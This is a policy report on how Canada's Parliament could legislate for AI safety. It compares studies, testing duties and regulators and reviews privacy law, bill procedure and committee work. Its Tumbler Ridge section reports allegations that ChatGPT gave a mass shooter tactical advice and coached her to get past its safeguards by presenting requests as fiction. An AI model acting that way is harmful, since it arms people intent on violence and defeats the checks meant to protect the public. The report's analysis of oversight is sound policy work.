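# Legislative options for AI safety in Canada: studies, testing duties and regulators compared

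## What Parliament can do about advanced AI, and what Canada already has

Canada has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The only serious attempt, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), died in January 2025 before Parliament had passed it. Some older and narrower rules apply to AI, such as privacy statutes, a directive to federal departments and a guideline for banks, but none requires developers to check a model for dangers before offering it to Canadians. Parliament could change that in several ways, which differ considerably in cost, speed and force. It has been under pressure to choose one since a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

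People worry about several kinds of harm from advanced AI (or frontier AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the systems built on them. Someone might misuse a model to prepare an attack with a biological virus, computer code or a gun. Developers might lose control of a system that acts against their intentions and that they cannot stop or correct. In the extreme case, that system would be a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chatbots can also harm ordinary users, for instance by encouraging someone who is already suicidal. People in the industry disagree sharply about the extreme outcomes. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) quoted Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". It also quoted Aidan Gomez,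 head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who dismissed numerical estimates of extinction risk as a "gut vibe check". Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, would not say whether AI poses an existential risk, only that "we take all the risks seriously".

Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of capital and computing hardware, and the firms that have both are mainly American, followed by Chinese ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are all based in the United States. Cohere is Canadian, but it works on a much smaller scale. Canada can set conditions on offering foreign models to Canadians, but it has far less control over what foreign developers do in the months before a model goes on sale, when they make most of the decisions that matter for safety.

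### Three instruments

Parliament's mildest option is to study AI. In a committee study, MPs or senators hear witnesses and publish a report with recommendations. The government can also pay researchers to find out what AI systems do and how to make them safer, as it does through the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal research body. Studies and funded research produce knowledge and sometimes political momentum, but they don't require companies to do anything.

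Parliament can bind AI developers by writing duties into an Act. A testing duty, for example, would require a developer to examine a system for specified dangers, or to let others examine it. Parliament could also require developers to report serious incidents, keep records or warn the police of a threat. Unlike ignoring a request, ignoring a duty can lead to a fine, a prosecution or a lawsuit that the victim is more likely to win, but only if someone notices the breach.

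A regulator is a public body that an Act empowers to supervise companies and enforce rules. Canada has one for banks, one for broadcasting and one for nuclear power. A large part of a regulator's job is noticing problems, and its staff can demand documents, inspect, rule on individual cases and follow a technology as it changes. They also need salaries every year, and in AI they need skills for which private companies pay very well. Without legal duties to enforce, a regulator can do little more than study the industry, at considerable expense. Those duties also need a regulator, because otherwise enforcement depends on a prosecutor or plaintiff, who usually acts only after the damage has occurred.

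### Acts, regulations and the path of a bill

An Act, or statute, is a law passed by the House of Commons and the Senate that has received royal assent. Most Acts leave the detail to regulations, which cabinet, a minister or an agency makes later. According to UBC Library's *Law* guide, regulations are as binding as statutes, but only if an enabling Act expressly grants the power to make them.

An AI Act might require developers of "advanced models" to test for "serious risks" and leave regulations to define both phrases. Cabinet could then move the threshold as models improve, without a new bill. But MPs would be voting for a duty whose content they had not seen, and companies would have nothing definite to comply with until the regulations were made. Making regulations also takes time. According to Department of Justice Canada's *How new laws and regulations are created*, officials analyse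 the problem and consult, then government lawyers draft the regulations. The minister or the Treasury Board (a cabinet committee) approves a draft, and the *Canada Gazette*, the government's official newspaper, publishes it for comment. Officials then revise the draft, and the *Gazette* publishes the final text.

A government bill begins in cabinet. Barnes (2025), in *The Legislative Process*, a guide from the Library of Parliament, traces the departmental consultations, the memorandum asking cabinet for approval and the drafting in two languages, all of which come before any MP sees a text. Then, for a bill that starts in the House of Commons, as most do:

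1. First reading: a minister introduces the bill, usually after 48 hours' notice, and there is no debate.
2. Second reading: MPs debate the principle of the bill and vote on sending it to a committee.
3. Committee stage: a committee can hear witnesses, goes through the bill clause by clause and reports it back, with or without amendments.
4. Report stage: MPs can propose further amendments.
5. Third reading: MPs debate and vote on the final version.
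6. Senate: senators take the bill through similar stages. If they amend it, it goes back to the Commons, since both houses must pass an identical text.
7. Royal assent: the Governor General or a deputy assents, and the bill becomes an Act.
8. Coming into force: the Act takes effect, perhaps the same day and perhaps much later.

Once MPs have approved a bill's principle at second reading, the committee cannot amend beyond it. But a minister may instead send the bill to committee before second reading, after at most five hours of debate. Members can then propose changes to the bill's scope, according to the House of Commons' *Legislative Process* page. This could save an AI bill that covers the wrong things, which matters because people argue mostly about what an AI law should cover.

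A bill that spends public funds must start in the Commons and needs a royal recommendation, the government's formal consent, before it can pass. Only the government can obtain one. A new regulator would need public funds, so in practice ministers can block a bill to create one by not seeking the recommendation.

Royal assent also doesn't always bring an Act into force. An Act takes effect on the day of assent unless its text provides otherwise, and often the text names another date or lets cabinet choose one. Barnes recounts that by 2008 some Acts had been waiting for decades, so Parliament passed another Act that repeals, each 31 December, legislation still not in force ten years after assent. The commencement clause, usually on a bill's last page, is therefore worth checking when judging an AI bill.

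AI legislation has no fixed timetable. Bill C-27, which contained AIDA, had been in Parliament for two and a half years when it died at the end of the session in January 2025. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* points out that Ontario passed a law on AI in its public sector in only six months.

### The rules that already apply

The federal privacy law for business is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). It covers private organisations that collect, use or disclose personal information in the course of commercial activity. *PIPEDA requirements in brief*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, lists the ten principles these organisations must follow, including consent, limits on collection, accuracy and safeguards. Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec have similar laws.

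PIPEDA applies to AI developers because they train models on text that contains personal information. The federal commissioner and the privacy regulators of those three provinces jointly investigated ChatGPT and issued their findings on 6 May 2026 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). They concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy law when it first trained ChatGPT. The company had gathered vast amounts of personal information without valid consent, possibly including people's health conditions and political views and information about children. It had also released ChatGPT before fully addressing privacy risks it knew about. The Office's *Backgrounder* on the case reports that OpenAI now uses a tool to detect and mask names and phone numbers in its training data, and that it must report to the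 regulators every quarter until it has met its remaining commitments.

The ChatGPT privacy investigation is the best evidence that existing Canadian law can change how a foreign AI company behaves. It also shows the law's limits. The findings came nearly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they concerned early models that OpenAI had already retired. British Columbia and Alberta, whose consent rules differ from the federal ones, still consider the complaint unresolved. The federal commissioner cannot issue orders or fines under PIPEDA and has to go to the Federal Court, as the law firm Constangy notes in its guide to the Act. The larger limit is that PIPEDA only covers how personal information is handled. A developer could train a model entirely on data that people had willingly provided without breaking PIPEDA, even though the model might help somebody plan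 a murder.

Quebec's private-sector privacy statute, which a 2021 reform called Law 25 rewrote, goes further. Its section on automated decisions took effect on 22 September 2023, according to Fasken's *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector Annotated*. A business that decides something about a person exclusively by automated processing of personal information must tell them so. On request, it must also give the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the person must have a chance to put their case to an employee who can review it. The Québec Official Publisher's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* also sets out the provincial regulator's powers: it can demand information from anyone, and its inspectors can enter a business and copy documents. These rules help an applicant whom an algorithm has turned down for a loan, but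 the duties on automated decisions don't apply if an employee takes a genuine part in the decision. A chatbot that talks a user into something also has not made a "decision" about them in the ordinary sense.

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, the federal government's best-known AI rule, binds only the federal government. It applies to about 97 federal institutions and to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Departments must assess a system's impact, test it, be open about it and give people a way to challenge the result. The directive is broader than Quebec's law in that it covers systems that merely assist an official. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces, national security systems or pure research. It is a Treasury Board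 instruction to departments, backed by budget restrictions and audits, so it affects private companies only if they want to sell to the federal government.

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, has a guideline on "model risk", the risk that a bank's mathematical or AI models mislead it. From 1 May 2027 it will cover all models at all federally regulated financial institutions. *Guideline E-23* (Munipalle), the letter that accompanied the final text, answers industry complaints one by one. Some respondents asked what to do about vendors who refuse to hand over enough documentation. OSFI made no exception for these cases, so each bank must still get what it needs. This puts some pressure on AI developers, through their bank customers, to show that a model is safe for the bank, but a bank has no reason to ask whether the same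 model could help someone else build a weapon.

Canada's other rules for AI are spread across separate laws and a voluntary code. In *Finding the balance* (2026), the law firm Osler lists Ontario's rule that employers disclose AI screening of job applicants, the vehicle safety laws that apply to self-driving cars, and human rights statutes that forbid discrimination by software as much as by people. The voluntary code, for developers of generative AI, dates from September 2023 and is not legally binding, even on signatories. By March 2025, 51 organisations had signed it, according to the AI Governance Tracker's *Policy* pages.

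All these rules apply to personal data, to decisions about a particular person, or to particular kinds of AI users, such as banks or government departments. The developer of a general-purpose model has no specific duty, simply as its developer, to test it for dangerous capabilities before release. The developer also does not have to tell the government that a much stronger model is coming, report a serious incident, or hold a model back when tests go badly. No federal official has the power to require any of this.

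Osler thinks Canada should begin by enforcing its existing laws, because consumer protection, product liability and human rights law already forbid many AI harms, and because regulators like OSFI know their own industries. This seems right for harms that resemble old ones, but it works much less well for dangers that appear before anyone is a customer or has been injured. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, acknowledges that general laws cover some AI harms, but notes that AI-specific laws can set rules earlier, while a company is still developing the system. Osler also wants a "backstop" Act that would let the government respond quickly to unforeseen harms.

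### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, then herself.

Ten days later OpenAI disclosed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in 2025 for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". In a letter to Solomon, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it, because they had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's threshold required. About a dozen employees had debated calling the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report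 summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the shootings.

The company told reporters that it set a high threshold because needless referrals raise privacy concerns and cause distress when officers arrive unannounced at someone's door, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It is unclear whether a call to police would have prevented the killings. Police already knew the household and had visited several times over mental health concerns.

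Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety officials to Ottawa for a meeting on 24 February. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that he complained afterwards of a lack of "concrete changes" and that Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation. In a letter two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria in the intervening months and would now refer the same account to the police. She promised a direct line to Canadian law enforcement, referrals to local help for users in distress, and better detection of banned users who return. The last promise arose because Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public.

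OpenAI, a private company, set the threshold for reporting, applied it and later changed it, and Canadian law played no part at any stage. Privacy law was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Quebec's statute did not govern this case, but it shows how such laws can work. It lets a business disclose personal information without consent where there is reasonable cause to believe that someone faces a serious and urgent risk of death, and it protects a business that does so in good faith, but it does not require disclosure. CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, calls this the "reporting gap". Osler warns that a broad duty to report would push AI companies to monitor their users more closely. That objection is relevant to how the duty is written and how high the threshold is set, but it is a less persuasive reason to leave the threshold to OpenAI, which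 was already reading the flagged conversations.

In September, the American magazine *Mother Jones* published what it presented as Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources. According to CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026), the chatbot had given her tactical advice about mass killing and coached her on getting past its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, OpenAI failed in two ways that call for different remedies. A reporting duty addresses a company's failure to report a threat it has seen, but it doesn't address safeguards that fail when a user calls a request hypothetical. Testers can look for that weakness before a model is released.

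The courts have been slow, and much of the litigation is abroad. Victims' families, witnesses and the British Columbia government are suing OpenAI in California, where the company argues that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). On 3 December 2026, a judge there ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to produce certain documents, and OpenAI challenged that order in the province's Supreme Court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The RCMP says that every company it has asked for information has complied, but its role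 is to investigate crimes, and it has no mandate to make products safer for future users.

The debate in Ottawa is now about which law to change. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants amendments to the Criminal Code that would make AI companies accountable. Fraser's office replied that criminal law is already "technology-neutral" and pointed to Bill C-34, the government's proposal to put duties on chatbot companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, sided with the government, arguing in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) that existing offences together with C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. That may be true for cases like Tumbler Ridge, which put AI on Parliament's agenda as a question about chatbots and their users. But a law that fully resolved that question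 could still fail to address loss of control over AI.

### Outline, 2017 to December 2026

- 2017: Canada adopts a national AI strategy, the first country to do so.
- 2019: The Treasury Board issues the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.
- 2020: Canada helps to found the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum.
- June 2022: The government introduces Bill C-27, which contains AIDA.
- 27 September 2023: The government launches its voluntary code for generative AI.
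- November 2024: The government launches CAISI.
- 6 January 2025: Parliament's session ends and Bill C-27 dies.
- June 2025: OpenAI bans Van Rootselaar's account and does not tell the police.
- 11 September 2025: OSFI publishes the final guideline on model risk, a date that Blakes' *OSFI releases final Guideline E-23 for model risk management* gives.
- October 2025: A 30-day federal consultation on AI strategy draws more than 11,300 responses, by the AI Governance Tracker's figures.
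- 10 February 2026: The Tumbler Ridge shooting.
- 24 February 2026: Federal ministers meet OpenAI in Ottawa.
- 6 May 2026: Four privacy regulators find that OpenAI broke Canadian privacy law.
- June 2026: The government introduces Bill C-34 and Bill C-36, a new private-sector privacy law.
- Early September 2026: Witnesses to the shooting announce 30 new lawsuits, the subject of The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).
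- 16 September 2026: Solomon announces up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for LawZero, the AI safety non-profit of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.
- 24 September 2026: *Mother Jones* publishes its account of the chats.
- 29 September 2026: Prime Minister Mark Carney says Parliament will address AI safety this session.
- 30 October 2026: News breaks of OpenAI's court challenge to the British Columbia privacy order.
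- November 2026: OpenAI asks the California court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.
- 3 December 2026: The California judge orders the release of the chat logs.

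## What a single MP or senator can start

Ministers control most of Parliament's time, but an MP or senator outside cabinet can take several steps alone. The easy ones produce information or draw attention to an issue. An MP or senator can also introduce their own bill to change the law, though few such bills pass and none can spend public money without the government's consent.

A written question takes very little effort. An MP may keep up to four at a time on the Order Paper, the House's published agenda, and can request answers within 45 days. The MP could ask how many models CAISI has tested, what it found and whether any company refused it access. The answers may contain little, because ministers can only share what the government knows and no law requires developers to report to Ottawa. The government also replies within 45 days to any petition an MP presents that has at least 25 signatures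 on paper or 500 online, though the reply often restates existing policy.

A motion for a committee study needs more support from colleagues. House of Commons committees can choose subjects within their mandates, so a member only has to win a vote in the committee. The Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics based its study of AI on such a motion, which is recorded in its *Evidence* (2025). Senate committees normally need permission from the whole Senate. Senator Rosemary Moodie asked for it on 2 October 2025, in a motion that the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology reprints in its report. Moodie also opened an inquiry, a Senate debate that ends without a vote. Klyne used the inquiry to call for independent oversight with enforcement power in *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

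A proposed standing committee on AI may soon give MPs a permanent place for such motions. The proposal was attracting interest across parties by 1 December, according to Legree (2026) in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*.

Amendments are probably the most underrated tool. A member of the committee examining a government bill can propose adding a duty to it. If the amendment survives, the duty becomes law as part of a bill that ministers want passed. The amendment must fit within the bill's scope and cannot add spending that the government has not approved. The Commons gives committee seats only to parties with at least 12 MPs, which puts smaller parties, including the New Democratic Party (NDP), at a disadvantage.

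Senators can also amend government bills, and the Commons often accepts at least some of their changes. A table of every bill's progress in the Senate of Canada's *Debates of the Senate (Hansard)* (2026) shows that senators had amended five government bills from the Commons by 5 November 2026. MPs accepted the changes to two bills, accepted some of the changes to two others and rejected those to the fifth. The Senate dropped the changes that MPs rejected.

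### The path of a private member's bill

Any MP can introduce a bill, and the House's lawyers will help draft it. Debating time is scarce, since private members' business gets only about an hour per sitting day. At the start of a Parliament, the House draws MPs' names at random. Ministers and parliamentary secretaries cannot use the places they draw. The first 30 eligible members with a bill or motion ready enter the "order of precedence", which is the queue for debate, and the House adds 15 more when the queue runs low. The House does not debate bills outside the queue, though they are printed and an MP can hold a news conference about them.

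A subcommittee then checks whether each item may go to a vote. It can exclude a bill that falls outside federal jurisdiction, clearly violates the Constitution, repeats a question that the House has already decided in the session, or concerns a matter already before the House as government business. Under the last rule, a private member's bill about chatbots might not get a vote while Bill C-34 is on the agenda, but a bill about testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities would be harder to exclude.

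Bill C-225, a Criminal Code amendment from the Conservative MP Frank Caputo, is a good example of how fast a private member's bill can move when it goes through every stage. Caputo introduced it on 18 September 2025, and by 3 October it was first in the queue, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Order Paper and Notice Paper* (2025). A private member's bill gets up to two hours of debate at second reading. After the first hour, it drops to the bottom of the queue and has to work its way up again. The vote is usually deferred to a Wednesday, and MPs sent C-225 to the justice committee on Wednesday 3 December, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Journals No. 66* (2025).

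A committee has 60 sitting days to consider a private member's bill and can ask for 30 more. If it does nothing in that time, the House treats the bill as reported without amendment, so a hostile committee cannot stop a bill by ignoring it. MPs then usually have two more hours for report stage and third reading. C-225 reached the Senate on 28 April 2026 and received royal assent on 17 June, nine months after its introduction. An MP who draws a lower place in the order for debate than C-225's sponsor did could wait years for the first hour.

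Senators can raise a Senate public bill on any sitting day without drawing lots, but no deadline forces a vote. A bill that passes then needs an MP to sponsor it in the Commons, where it joins the bottom of the queue. On 1 October 2025, the Senate passed a bill to create Ukrainian Heritage Month, and the bill became law nearly thirteen months later. A senator's bill to regulate AI companies would likely take at least as long and face considerably more debate.

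Few bills from individual MPs or senators become law. Judging by the bill numbers, MPs outside cabinet had introduced at least 81 bills by June 2026, and only two had become law by 5 November. Three of the 53 senators' bills had become law, two of which created heritage months. The share will rise, because this Parliament could last until 2029. Caputo's bill was one of the two from MPs. The other, a Bloc Québécois bill protecting dairy and poultry farmers in trade talks, went through every stage in the Senate in one week of June 2025. All parties supported it in the Commons, and bills with that much agreement can move much faster than the usual timetable.

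### Votes in the current House

When this Parliament opened in May 2025, the Commons had 169 Liberals, 144 Conservatives, 22 Bloc members, seven New Democrats and one Green, according to Catholic Conscience's *Canada* (2025). A majority is 172 of the 343 seats. Several opposition MPs then joined the Liberals, who also won three by-elections on 13 April 2026. The Liberals then had 174 seats, against 140 Conservatives, 22 Bloc members, six New Democrats and one Green.

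A bill that the government opposes therefore fails unless some Liberals vote for it or stay away. The Speaker, a Liberal, votes only to break a tie, so on the April numbers three Liberal votes would be enough to pass it if every opposition MP also voted for it.

But opposition parties seldom unite like this. In October, the Parliament of Canada's bill register listed 60 private members' bills, numbered C-222 to C-281, of which eight had already been defeated at second reading. All eight came from opposition MPs: five Conservatives, two Bloc members and one New Democrat. Seven were defeated before the April by-elections, when the Liberals still had no majority, so either their sponsors had failed to win over the other opposition parties or too many opposition MPs had missed the votes. An AI bill written to please only the sponsor's own party would probably be defeated too.

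### Bills that cost money

The need for a royal recommendation comes from section 54 of the Constitution Act, 1867. An MP can introduce a bill that requires one, and the House can debate it and send it to committee. But the Speaker will not allow the final vote at third reading unless a minister has provided the recommendation. A senator cannot introduce such a bill because it must begin in the Commons.

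The Speaker decides case by case what counts as new spending. A new agency counts, and so does a new function for an existing agency if it goes well beyond the current mandate. A bill to give CAISI a guaranteed budget, or to set up an AI regulator with inspectors, would therefore need the government's consent. A bill that imposes duties on private companies usually would not, because the companies pay for compliance and existing police, courts or departments can enforce it. An MP could propose that every developer of frontier models test them for specified dangers and publish the results, but could not propose a new office to check whether the tests were adequate.

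Many MPs avoid the problem by introducing bills that require a minister to write a national strategy or framework. Nine of the 60 bills in the register do this, on subjects from flood forecasting to the durability of home appliances. A bill requiring a "national framework on advanced AI" would be easy to draft and would probably need no royal recommendation. Whether it achieved anything would depend on the minister, as MPs learned from a 2007 climate law.

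### Three laws that began outside cabinet

The Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act started as a bill from Pablo Rodriguez, then a Liberal opposition MP. Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but Stephen Harper's minority Conservative government did not intend to meet the target. The opposition parties passed the bill over the government's objections. The Speaker had ruled that the bill needed no royal recommendation because it did not itself authorise spending. From June 2007, the environment minister had 60 days to publish a plan for meeting the target, and cabinet had 180 days to make the necessary regulations.

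The minister published a plan on time, but it stated that Canada would not meet the target. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, took the government to the Federal Court, which dismissed the case in 2008. The judge held that the quality of the plan and the choice of regulations were matters of policy, for which the government answered to Parliament and voters. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Parliament repealed the Act in 2012, once the Conservatives had a majority.

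The judge did suggest that a court might step in if a minister produced no plan at all. An AI bill could therefore require the government to publish a specific document by a specific date, because a court can check whether it has done so. A duty to "ensure that advanced AI is safe" would be as hard to enforce as the Kyoto target. A duty that binds companies and takes effect without further regulations would be better still, since a government that dislikes the Act would have less opportunity to let it lapse.

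The Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 took that route. Senator James Cowan introduced it in 2015, after earlier attempts had failed, and the Liberal MP Rob Oliphant sponsored it in the Commons. The Act makes it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test, or disclose the results, as a condition of a contract or service. The maximum penalty is a fine of $1 million and five years in prison. The Act created no agency and did not depend on regulations that cabinet could delay. Insurers opposed it, and so did Justin Trudeau's cabinet, which considered it an intrusion on provincial powers and tried to remove its central provisions.

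On 8 March 2017 the Commons passed the Genetic Non-Discrimination Act by 222 votes to 60. The Liberals had a comfortable majority, but most of their backbenchers voted against their own ministers. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld the Act in 2020. The bill had advantages over any AI bill because it was short and voters could easily imagine an insurer asking for their DNA, while few people can picture a dangerous-capability test as easily. Even so, the vote is the best evidence that a majority government can lose on a private bill.

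The third law is the Fighting Against Forced Labour and Child Labour in Supply Chains Act. People still call it Bill S-211, although that number now belongs to a bill on sports-betting advertisements. Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne introduced it, and it passed in May 2023 and took effect in January 2024. It covers companies listed on a Canadian stock exchange, as well as other companies with a connection to Canada that meet two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $40 million in revenue and 250 employees. By 31 May each year, these companies must publish a board-approved report on what they did to reduce the risk of forced and child labour in their supply chains, and file it with the public safety minister. The minister can send inspectors into a company's premises, and a company that fails to report or publishes a misleading report can be fined up to $250,000.

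Companies and public bodies filed roughly 6,000 reports in the first year, which is a lot for a law that began with one senator. It is harder to judge how well companies have complied with the law's purpose. They decide for themselves whether they meet the thresholds, so nobody knows how many should have filed and did not. At first, the department explained the law and did not prosecute anyone. The Act requires companies to report but not to improve, so a company can comply by truthfully reporting that it took no steps.

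Of the three laws, S-211 is the closest model for a private member's bill on AI. Such a bill could require large developers to file an annual report, signed by a director, on which dangers they tested for and what they found. It would use an existing department and probably survive a ruling on the royal recommendation. It would also share S-211's weakness, because a department without AI specialists could count the reports but not tell a serious test from a superficial one.

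### The AI bills of this Parliament

None of the AI-related bills MPs have put forward so far resembles that model. The most detailed is Bill C-277, on deepfakes, which the Liberal MP Michael Coteau introduced on 6 May 2026. *Bill C-277* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a deepfake as a photo, video or audio recording that someone has made or altered with AI to pass as an authentic recording of a person. Online platforms would have to set up a process for identifying deepfakes and take reasonable steps to label them. They would also have to try to prevent deepfakes that may cause significant harm, such as humiliation or lost work, and remove any of these they found as soon as feasible.

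The privacy lawyer David Fraser objects that this would place an undue burden on platforms (Guly, 2026, *MP's deepfakes bill would burden platforms, privacy lawyer says*). The definitions partly support his objection. They set no minimum size, so a hobbyist's discussion forum would have the same duties as Facebook. Cabinet "may", but does not have to, make regulations that set the penalties and specify which breaches attract them. If a government that disliked the Act made no regulations, platforms would face no penalty under that scheme. In October the bill was still outside the order of precedence.

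Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner introduced Bill C-216 in June 2025. According to the summary on MyParliament, it would require platforms to provide a safe online environment for minors. It would also amend the Criminal Code to cover fake intimate images of children or adults, including AI-made ones, that someone shares without the consent of the person shown. MyParliament lists second reading as not yet started.

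On 23 November 2026 the New Democrat Jenny Kwan introduced a bill to ban surveillance pricing, the use of personal data and algorithms to work out how much an individual customer would pay. According to the Western Standard's *NDP proposes ban on personalized pricing using consumer data*, the NDP leader, Avi Lewis, presented it as part of a wider push for "more guardrails" on technology companies. The bill is unlikely to be debated, because Kwan already used her turn on an export-permits bill, which the House defeated in March, and MPs generally get a second turn only after everyone else on the list has had a first.

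The ethics committee was studying the same practice that day. Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, told the committee that his office would issue formal guidance within months on how existing privacy law applies, according to Global News' *Canadians should be warned when targeted by surveillance pricing*. The guidance will almost certainly arrive sooner than a ban, though it is a much weaker measure.

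None of the Senate's 53 public bills has AI in its title. The closest is Miville-Dechêne's S-209, which would restrict young people's access to online pornography. The Senate passed it in April 2026, and MPs were debating it at second reading in September.

None of these bills addresses loss of control or models that could help someone build a weapon. In Britain, Alex Sobel, an MP from the governing Labour Party, proposed a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence and let the government restrict its "precursors". Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives the bill little chance without government support and treats it mainly as a way to put pressure on ministers. A Canadian MP could introduce a similar bill within days. Even outside the order of precedence, it would give supporters a specific text to argue over.

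## Committee studies: how they work and what they have produced

Most of Parliament's work on AI since the autumn of 2025 has taken place in committees. At least eight have held hearings, five in the House of Commons and three in the Senate, and at least three have published reports. One Senate committee has recommended compulsory testing before release and an independent regulator for AI as a whole, which is more than the government has proposed. So far, no bill has clearly adopted a recommendation from these studies.

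### From motion to government response

The motion that starts a study normally sets the study's subject and often the number of meetings. The parties or groups then propose witnesses, the clerk invites them, and anyone else can send a written brief.

Witnesses usually speak for about five minutes and then take questions in timed turns. When Evan Solomon, the AI minister, appeared before the Commons industry committee on 15 June 2026, each party's first turn lasted six minutes, including answers, according to the transcript (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2026). A minister can use up much of that time. When one Liberal MP asked how the new privacy bill would give Canadians confidence that their data was secure, Solomon talked about data centres, listed several funding programs and read out praise for his strategy from the head of a data-centre company.

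After the hearings, analysts from the Library of Parliament draft a report and the members revise it in private. Commons members who disagree with the result can ask to append a dissenting opinion. The committee then presents the report to its chamber.

A Commons committee can request a comprehensive response from the government, due within 120 days of the committee presenting its report. After such a request, the House cannot debate a motion to adopt the report until the response arrives or the 120 days run out. In the Senate, the whole chamber has to adopt the report and request a response, and the government then has 150 days. In both cases ministers have to reply, but they may reject every recommendation and face no automatic penalty for being late. A general election ends any unfinished study, although a new committee can vote to reuse the old evidence.

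### What a committee can compel

Committees in both chambers can send for "persons, papers and records". They nearly always invite witnesses first, but they can summon those who decline and can take evidence under oath. Parliamentary privilege also prevents Canadian courts from using testimony against the person who gave it. This could matter a great deal in AI, where a few companies hold much of what is known about dangerous systems. An employee could describe a safety problem to MPs despite having signed a confidentiality agreement, although a court in California might not recognise the protection.

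Committees also have little power to summon people outside Canada. In 2019 the Commons ethics committee summoned Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, who then ran Facebook, to a hearing in Ottawa. Neither came, and the committee could only vote to have a summons waiting if they entered Canada. The same limit applies to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google while they are abroad. A committee can summon the companies' Canadian staff, but they may know little about decisions made at headquarters.

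Documents held in Ottawa should be easier to get. Minutes of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research record that the Bloc MP Maxime Blanchette-Joncas moved that two federal departments hand over a set of documents within seven days. If a department refuses such an order, the committee cannot punish anyone itself and has to report the refusal to the House, which can find the offender in contempt. The House did so in June 2021, and the Speaker reprimanded the head of the Public Health Agency in the chamber for withholding papers about a laboratory in Winnipeg. The government still did not release the full papers before the election that summer.

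No study can change the law. Even if the whole House votes to adopt a report, the vote only expresses an opinion.

### The studies of this Parliament

| Committee | Subject | Evidence | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons ethics | Challenges posed by AI and its regulation | Hearings from 2025 into 2026 | Unfinished in April 2026 |
| Commons industry | Opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in strategic industries | Hearings until June 2026 | Hearings over |
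| Commons heritage | AI and the creative industries | 7 meetings, 43 witnesses | Report in April 2026, 13 recommendations |
| Commons science and research | AI | Ran two meetings over plan | Hearings under way in February 2026 |
| Commons status of women | Effects of AI on women | Four weeks, dozens of witnesses | Hearings in November 2026 |
| Senate social affairs | Impact of AI in Canada | 6 meetings, 29 witnesses | Interim report in June 2026, final report due 31 December |
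| Senate human rights | AI, human rights and economic security | Hearings from February to May 2026 | Report out by 1 December 2026 |
| Senate transport and communications | Regulation of AI | Hearings in spring 2026 | Hearings under way in April 2026 |

The ethics committee was among the first to start. Its members adopted their motion on 17 September 2025, according to a transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2026). They heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, in January, and from the privacy commissioner and Solomon in February. The study then stalled, which the committee's Conservative chair, John Brassard, blamed on competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI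 committee* (2026). By November the members were hearing evidence on surveillance pricing, a much narrower subject.

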